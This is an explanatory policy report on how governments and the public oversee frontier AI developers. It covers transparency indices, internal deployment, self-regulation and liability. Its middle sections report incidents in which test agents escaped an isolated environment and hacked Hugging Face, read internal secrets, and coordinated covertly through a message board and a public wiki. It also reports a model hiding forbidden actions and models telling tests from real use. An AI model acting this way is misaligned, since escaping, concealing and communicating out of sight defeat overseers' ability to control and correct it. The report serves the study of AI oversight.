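# Public oversight of frontier AI development and the capacity of governments to provide it

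## What does overseeing a frontier AI developer involve?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code or operate a web browser, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did one job each. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, named models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples of the frontier in March 2025. All eight companies are American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a comparison of national AI programmes, found no other country on a credible path to building such models independently. Cost keeps the group small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that a company needs hundreds of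 millions of dollars to develop a leading system from scratch.

The US government funded and helped develop many earlier strategically important technologies, so its officials knew them first-hand. Frontier AI has no such history. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private companies hold the critical information about what the newest models can do. Anyone who wants to check on or correct these companies therefore starts without that information.

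### From training to release

A model passes through several stages, which overlap in practice.

| Stage | What the developer does | Where an outsider could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers and filters text, images and other examples, many of them from the internet | Inspect the data, for instance for dangerous biological knowledge |
| Pre-training | Runs the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Receive notice of the run; predict the model's abilities from smaller, similar models |
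| Post-training | Refines the model with examples and rewards, and tests it between rounds | Test intermediate versions, including versions without safeguards |
| System integration | Adds filters, web access and other tools | Try to get past the filters |
| Internal deployment | Puts the model to work inside the company | Review safeguards before use begins; receive regular reports and accounts of incidents |
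| Release | Opens the model to partners, customers or the public | Test for dangerous abilities beforehand; approve, delay or restrict the launch |
| After release | Watches how people use the model and updates it | Collect reports of harm; study effects on society; press for a recall |

An overseer can learn much more about a released model than about one used only inside the company, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats internal deployment and release as a single stage. Problems with a released model can come to light through user complaints, press coverage and academic experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals, although the model may be more dangerous there. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let a model change its code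 or start new training runs. In other risky industries, the state gets involved much earlier. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants, and drug companies must send their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

How a developer releases a model also affects when an overseer has to act. The developer can later restrict or withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once it has published them. An overseer who wants to prevent harm from a model with published weights therefore has to act before publication.

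Claude Mythos Preview shows how these stages work in practice. Anthropic described the model in April 2026 in a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Early signs during training suggested that the model was unusually capable. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, and internal use began on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The general public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for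 general use* (2026). That was more than three months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

The 24-hour check did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An inspector who visited once, before internal use began, would have missed it too. The problem grows as developers build agents, systems that plan and act on their own over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that agents blur the boundaries between stages, and that tests before deployment are a poor guide to what agents do in operation.

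### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight consists of four tasks: getting information, judging it, deciding what must change, and making the decision stick.

Overseers can get information from the developer's own reports or from outsiders' tests. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that reports alone are not enough. Developers have reasons to misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, and even an honest developer will overlook faults in something so complicated. Facts about the company are as useful as facts about the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how long their internal models work without human steering, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

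Overseers cannot judge this information from test scores alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of the company's objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and on staff impressions, which it called "inherently subjective". An outside overseer with less experience of the model would have found it even harder to assess.

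Deciding what must change requires a standard for how much risk is too much. Developers have mostly set this standard themselves, in frontier safety policies. In these documents, a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as running more tests, strengthening a safeguard, narrowing the release or halting training.

A decision can be enforced when somebody can check that the company has complied and can penalize refusal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, makes a company liable if it breaks its own published policy. The law partly meets these conditions, but it still lets the company write the policy.

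To oversee a frontier AI developer, an agency must find out what is happening inside the company, understand it, decide what the company must do, and enforce that decision. All four tasks are necessary. Suppose that a model used inside a company starts taking actions that its instructions forbid, and hiding them. Anthropic has reported rare cases of both. An agency that never hears of this will do nothing. If it gets the logs but employs nobody who can tell a software fault from a pattern of concealment, it cannot make use of them. If its staff recognise the danger but have no authority to say what the company must do, they can only express concern. And if the agency orders the company to take the model off its internal systems but can neither inspect those systems nor impose a penalty, the company can carry on as before.

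### Public scrutiny and government oversight

These tasks can be carried out through public scrutiny or government oversight. Public scrutiny is the examination of developers by anyone outside them, including citizens, journalists, researchers, courts and legislatures. Government oversight is examination and correction by a public body, whether or not it publishes its findings. Such bodies include the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law against developers of general-purpose models; Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI); and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

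The law can require an AI developer to inform the public, the government, or both. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes transparency requirements, which make a company publish information, from reporting requirements, which make it give information to a government agency. Publication lets many more people examine the material, but it can expose trade secrets or help an attacker. A confidential report can include far more detail, but the public then has to trust the officials who read it. Charnock and colleagues suggest using both, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted outside experts.

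A government can therefore know what the public does not. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, and that the company shut both down for every customer to be sure of complying. The government cited national security but did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to the timeline of Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Customers could see that the models had been shut down and later restored, but they could not read the order or weigh the reasons for it.

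The public can also have information that no government acts on. In April, Anthropic reported in a public system card that Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems, and that the company found it "alarming" how fast the world was heading towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms. That same month, in a discussion of American whistleblower law, Winter and Bullock observed that a company could probably have released a similarly capable model to everyone without warning and without breaking any law.

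Public scrutiny can still prompt government oversight. Kwon and Casper describe a proposed US law that would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but only if they already knew which company to investigate. If a company has never released a model, nobody outside can alert officials to it.

### What a government needs

Oversight capacity is a government's practical ability to do the four tasks. Its six parts are legal powers, access, expertise, money, independence and political backing. Anderljung and colleagues list access, independence, resources and expertise among their requirements for effective outside scrutiny. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national oversight bodies on independence, legal authority, funding and staff.

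Legal powers let an agency demand documents, investigate, fine a company or stop a release. Access lets the agency examine the model itself, ideally in several versions, and records of how the company built and uses it. An agency may have one without the other. Where testing is voluntary, for example, an agency can have good access but no powers, and Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever controls access can veto the whole exercise.

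Oversight requires expertise beyond computing. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an agency needs people who understand such weapons, and few of them work outside government. Other specialists are easier to find but expensive. Winter and Bullock write that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. With enough money, an agency can hire some of these experts and buy the computing power for tests, but Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can prevent even a well-funded agency from getting the staff it needs.

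Independence means that neither the developer nor a politician dictates the findings. Anderljung and colleagues ask who chooses and pays the examiners, who sets their questions and who decides what happens to the results. If the developer makes these decisions, it can steer the outcome without lying. They cite Enron, the American energy company whose outside auditors failed to expose its fraud, partly because they depended on its management.

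Political backing is the willingness of elected leaders to support an agency when its decisions cost a powerful company money. It can conflict with independence, since an agency needs politicians to defend it without interfering in its conclusions. Without backing, the other parts can disappear quickly. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The proposal went no further after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

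The later comparisons of the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and other countries use these six parts.

### The range of arrangements

Governments can leave all four tasks to the developer, take over all of them, or stop at many points between.

Under pure self-regulation, a company or its industry writes and enforces the rules. In the version that Winter and Bullock attribute to libertarian writers, the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025.

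Under voluntary testing, an outside examiner tests a model only if the developer agrees. An American executive order of June 2026 takes this approach. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence.

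Some disclosure is required by law, though developers still make most of the judgements themselves. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for more detailed documents, some of which go to the AI Office.

In an audit, an independent organisation checks whether a company's safety policy is good enough and whether the company follows it. Ball would go further and have competing private bodies do much of the governing. Winter and Bullock support a role for such bodies but note that Ball's plan also depends on a competent government office to supervise them.

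Licensing reverses the burden of proof, much as medicines regulation does. A company may not lawfully build or release a model until it has satisfied the government that the model is safe.

With state ownership, the government becomes the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a single American project under direct government control. She suggests the state might establish one without formally nationalising any company, by using defence-production law to take control of the necessary computing power, though lawyers dispute how far that law reaches. Such a project would remove the knowledge gap between company and state, but the state would be checking itself. She therefore proposes a board with the legal authority to block the training of new models, an internal audit team, and a separate group to estimate the risk of catastrophe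 at each checkpoint.

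## How much of frontier AI development can outsiders see?

Every arrangement between pure self-regulation and state ownership requires someone outside the development team to know what the team is doing. Critics of the industry argue that outsiders know little, and that most of what they know comes late and from the companies themselves. How true this is depends on the stage of development.

### What developers publish

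Outsiders see almost nothing of the earliest stages of development. Developers describe their training data in general terms and rarely let anyone inspect it. Most do not reveal how much computing power a training run uses.

Post-training is a little more open. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. CSET wants every frontier company to publish such a document so that outside experts can tell whether a strange behaviour is a fault or a choice. These documents describe only what the company is aiming for, so outsiders cannot use them to check how far the training succeeded. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

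Outside testing before release has also depended largely on invitations from developers. In May 2026 a European Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to a new model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by then without discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Commission could not demand access until 2 August.

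Most of what the public can read about a frontier model comes out at or after its release. This includes system cards, frontier safety policies and risk reports. In a risk report, a developer explains how dangerous it thinks its current models are and why it considers its safeguards good enough. Developers report on themselves in all these documents and choose which tests and incidents to include. Their choices can affect what readers conclude. METR, an independent evaluation group, saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of a risk report, and in October 2026 it judged the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

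Once a model is on sale, anyone can prompt it and publish its responses, but only the company can see how its customers as a whole use it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academics at Stanford and other American universities have tried since 2023 to measure how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use and effects. The questions include how much computing power the final training run used and which outside parties evaluated the model before release.

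The researchers asked 13 companies to report on their own flagship models, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled the reports from public information, with some help from an AI agent.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest as a group, averaging 78, but none of them is usually counted as a frontier developer. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, so the overall average overstates how transparent frontier developers are.

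The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the latest fall comes from the team rewriting the questions and raising the standard for several of them. Only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

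The high average in 2024 depended on the researchers asking developers for information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that developers disclosed new information on about 16 questions each that year. Many of these facts were evidently safe to publish, but nobody had pressed the companies for them before.

Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Companies disclose much more about their safety tests, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects the model's ability or prior training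 on the test questions.

A company can score high on the index by disclosing a lot, even if its disclosures are incomplete or its model is unsafe. The index also covers flagship products, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both since superseded, so it provides little information about models that companies never release.

### Why internal deployment matters more than it did

Developers have always had their own staff try out models, and in 2026 those models also do a growing share of the research that produces the next ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, has collected the evidence for this. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. In July 2026 more than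 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

This makes the lack of outside scrutiny more serious in several ways. First, months can pass between internal use and public release, as they did with Mythos Preview. If a model speeds up research, the company can use those months to build its successor, so the system card published at release describes a stage of development the company has already passed. The company could also gain an advantage during that time, for example in hacking or persuasion, that nobody outside could measure. IFP lists such a concentration of power among the main risks, though it calls the risk speculative.

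Automation also makes outsiders less likely to hear about problems. A researcher who runs an experiment by hand may notice that something is wrong and tell a colleague, a journalist or a regulator. If agents run thousands of experiments and a few people read the summaries, fewer people can notice a problem.

How quickly this will happen is uncertain. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that improvement had accelerated with its Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP points out that much of the evidence consists of open letters and private company studies. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on the companies' word about how much AI research has become invisible to them.

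Developers disclose some of their internal practice. OpenAI has described a system in which one of its models reviews tens of millions of interactions by coding agents inside the company and flags suspicious ones, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. But outsiders cannot learn from a description of one monitor what else is happening inside the company, and much else was happening there in the summer of 2026.

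### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. Agents running on those models escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material to help them complete their test tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. Some came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, with reduced safeguards.

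The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lets readers compare what people inside the company knew with what everyone else knew.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert led back to a hacking test; they advised that the test need not stop |
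| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Somebody or something had taken control of an internal software service |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The two companies had been investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June |

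OpenAI reports that in early July even its own leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant. They had the faulty service repaired and told its maker about the flaw, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's management to report problems would have learned nothing useful before the attack, because management had not worked out what was happening.

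Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. It had detected and contained it without outside help and reported it to the police without knowing who the intruder was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files only after a new alert on 19 July, and then contacted the company again. According to Tom's Hardware, ten days passed before OpenAI told Hugging Face who was behind the attack. If OpenAI's chronology is right, OpenAI itself did not know for nearly all of that time.

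The public then waited five weeks for a full account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and that the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date. By the end of the month, the victim, Hugging Face, had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI, the company responsible, had given seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

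The public account of the incident also changed as more information came out. Two OpenAI employees described the incident at a security conference on 5 August. Küsters concluded from their talk, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agents' cooperation for about two months, until an outage exposed it. Three weeks later, the technical report said that a team had noticed the cooperation in May and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June. OpenAI had received warnings and had not acted on them, so the failure was one of management as much as of technology.

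The same report disclosed that agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). No outsider could have discovered this. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, assessed the models' behaviour separately, but they too worked by arrangement with OpenAI.

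Governments learned of the breach barely earlier than the public did. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Gao (2026) reported his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for a Chinese business newspaper. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before it disclosed the breach publicly (Foo, 2026). They said Anthropic had also given them advance notice of its own incidents, in which its models broke into the systems of three companies during tests. The officials expected more information from both developers.

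The two accounts are compatible, since the Commission can know things that members of the Parliament do not. But OpenAI found the evidence linking its models to Hugging Face on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so it could have given the Commission at most about a day's notice of that link.

OpenAI may not have been required to give the Commission even that. Küsters argues that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and that its incident-reporting duty applies to models already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, answers that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had duties.

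### An incident that OpenAI kept quiet

On 4 September, while OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the breach, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that they had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The agents had been using the site, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, to pass messages to each other. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history.

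OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Reuters established that its leaders had known for weeks. The company promised a framework for disclosing such events and filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it had received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki had stolen nothing and done no measurable damage, so neither deadline clearly applied.

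The public learned of both episodes because the agents left traces on computers outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own security staff, and the wiki kept a public edit history. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, the public would have learned of their behaviour only if OpenAI or one of its employees had disclosed it.

### Staff, leaks, lawsuits and filings

Employees sometimes speak publicly about their companies, though companies can make this expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. That May, Vox reported that departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. The affair revealed little about OpenAI's models, but it helped explain why earlier leavers had said so little.

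Others have gone to the authorities. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's staff agreements, which they believed illegally discouraged employees from warning regulators. Going to the authorities works best when somebody may have broken a law. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of frontier companies objected that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, a researcher who had seen the agents' message board in May 2026 might have been alarmed without being able to name an offence.

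Leaks avoid that difficulty, and they can be fast. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, unnamed sources told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had left notes for later versions during testing, and that the company had not known about the attack until it was over, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report confirms both points, but readers could not have known that at the time because they had no way to judge the sources or see what they had left out.

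Lawsuits produce firmer evidence, because a court can compel a company to hand over documents. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the company for using their books. In June 2025, the judge wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, and had later bought printed books in bulk to scan them. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The case exposed facts about training data, the subject on which Wan and colleagues found developers most secretive, but only years after the downloads and only because the facts bore on a copyright claim.

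Companies use securities filings to tell investors what may affect the value of their shares. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, disclosed in October 2025 that its stake had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Outsiders could infer from this that OpenAI had probably lost around $10 billion or more that quarter, a figure OpenAI had not announced. An overseer can use such numbers to judge how much commercial pressure a developer is under, but not to find out what a model is doing inside the company.

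### Which gaps secrecy can justify

Few businesses publish as much about the dangers of their own products as AI companies do, as the industry's defenders can point out. A system card may describe how a model deceived its testers or helped with an attack, and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face lists the company's own mistakes almost hour by hour. AI companies compare less well with other industries in what they tell the state. Küsters points out that independent investigators in aviation examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

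Some secrecy also protects people. Publishing the defences around a model's weights would help thieves, and detailed results from biological tests could help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI was right to report software flaws privately to the maker so that the maker could fix them. CSET adds that a government may want to keep a new capability quiet while it prepares a response. Companies keep other details as trade secrets because a rival could learn a good deal from a model's size, design, data sources or computing power.

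These reasons explain much of the silence on data and compute, but not all the differences between companies. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except a reward scheme for finding flaws and a policy on keeping users' data, and that it also disclosed things OpenAI did not. The two companies compete for the same customers and face the same risk of theft, so neither competition nor security can easily explain what OpenAI alone held back. A company would also give away little by stating how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

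The case for secrecy is weakest for incidents. The wiki posts were already on a public website, so OpenAI could have acknowledged them without teaching anyone a new attack. Disclosing when staff first noticed a problem would not reveal a trade secret. If details are dangerous to publish, a company can still give them to a government in confidence. Withholding them from the government as well requires a further justification, such as a fear that officials will leak or misuse them.

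The business scholar Tim Laseter warns in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that badly designed rules for compulsory disclosure could discourage voluntary reporting and leave both government and industry knowing less. A company that expects a fine for every admission will be tempted to admit less. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident. Even then, a company can report only what its staff recognise as a problem, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated the alert and let the test continue.

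## Should developers be left to regulate themselves?

After the security failures of summer 2026, the US government asked the developers to police themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the Trump administration's new name for AI. The companies accepted four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

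### The case for self-regulation

The people who understand a frontier model best are usually the ones who built it, and governments struggle to hire them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster, described the same difficulty. It thought that drilling regulators badly needed more expertise but were unlikely ever to match the oil companies' expertise.

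Technology can also change faster than the law, which legal scholars, among them Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, call the "pacing problem". For example, when the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it paid little attention to general-purpose models. Legislators were still debating the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they had to add rules for the models behind it. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has long argued that informal standards suit fast-moving technologies better, because a company can revise its own standard in weeks.

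Lawmakers who act early may choose the wrong standard. Several AI laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. That was a reasonable proxy for ability in 2023, but developers have since learned to get more from the same training compute, and to improve a model's answers by giving it more time to work on them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape a technology for decades, and they want lawmakers to be able to change both the measure a threshold uses and its value. CSET suggests that companies and officials could learn a lot by developing best practices before anybody writes binding rules. They might find, for instance, that defining an intolerable level of risk is practical, but that nobody can yet make a model resist every attempt to get past its safeguards.

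Some politicians and investors worry that regulation would protect large companies from competition. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, argued in 2023 that large developers would use fear of AI to win government protection from competitors. A start-up can't spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars of revenue, as a large company can. This is a better argument against broad AI rules than against rules for frontier developers, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can also afford a compliance department.

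Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If American developers had to wait for permission and Chinese developers did not, the most capable models might come from companies that American regulators have no authority over.

Supporters of self-regulation believe that developers would still be kept in check, because victims can sue a negligent company and customers can leave one they distrust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". The oil industry provides some evidence for this view. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims by the federal and state governments.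 In 1992 it introduced a company-wide safety system, and it later reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. According to *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the Trump administration took a similar view of AI until recently. It wanted the government to hold back until there was evidence that existing law was inadequate.

### Who bears the cost of an accident?

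Liability gives a company enough incentive to prevent harm only if the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million to make its testing environment more secure, and this would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost, so the developer should do the work.

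But suppose the developer would have to pay at most $20 billion after such an accident. Its expected saving is then 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million. That is less than the $50 million cost, so a company that cares only about profit declines. It would accept only if its liability were at least $50 billion, the point at which its expected saving equals the cost. The developer understands the danger but declines because other people would bear four-fifths of the loss.

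The $20 billion limit represents anything that stops victims from recovering their full losses. A company may go bankrupt, victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm, or a law may cap the damages. Even a developer as valuable as OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, could go bankrupt. Its shares would probably collapse after a major disaster, just when it needed to raise money for its victims. Some harms would also exceed any company's value. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which no court could make a company pay for.

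Courts can also take a long time to decide what a company owes. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Alaskan spill. In 2008, nineteen years after the accident, the Supreme Court cut the sum to $507.5 million.

Competition makes the problem worse, and higher liability may not solve it. If the $50 million precaution also delayed a launch, and the developer lost $200 million in profit to a rival, its total cost would be $250 million. Society would lose little from the delay, because customers would buy a similar product elsewhere. The developer would refuse to take the precaution even if it were liable for the whole $100 billion, since its expected saving would be only $100 million. If every developer had to take the same precaution, none would lose sales to the others, and the cost to each would fall back towards $50 million.

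CSET describes how this pressure may lead a company to release a model that crosses its own risk threshold because it expects a competitor to release a similar one anyway. Developers cannot easily solve the problem by agreeing to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein explain that members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint safety organisation, can lawfully share testing methods but might break antitrust law if they coordinated their releases. They propose that the president use the Defense Production Act to protect such agreements, which means that even voluntary restraint might need the government's help.

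Expertise does not remove these incentives. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some people at OpenAI had the relevant knowledge but did not make the decisions.

Self-regulation also faces a moral objection, which would apply even if developers judged every risk correctly. A customer who pays for an AI model accepts some risk in return for a benefit, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI agent never agreed to the risk. People exposed to a risk have a claim to a say in how large it may be. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) adds the practical point that people may resist even a technically sound scheme if they distrust the institution that runs it. Supporters of self-regulation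 can reply that voters already have a say, because they elect legislators who may decide to leave developers alone. That is true, but it means self-regulation depends on public permission, which voters can withdraw.

The pacing problem and competition with China remain serious objections to badly designed rules. A legislature can impose a general duty and let an agency set and update the technical details, instead of writing them into a statute. On China, Frazier and Rozenshtein think better testing would help the United States compete, because businesses and the armed forces will adopt powerful models sooner if they trust them. They doubt that market competition alone will produce the necessary understanding.

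### The chemical industry's experiment

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, and researchers have measured some of the results. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole chemical industry worsened. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

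Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have certain procedures, but not to achieve particular results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

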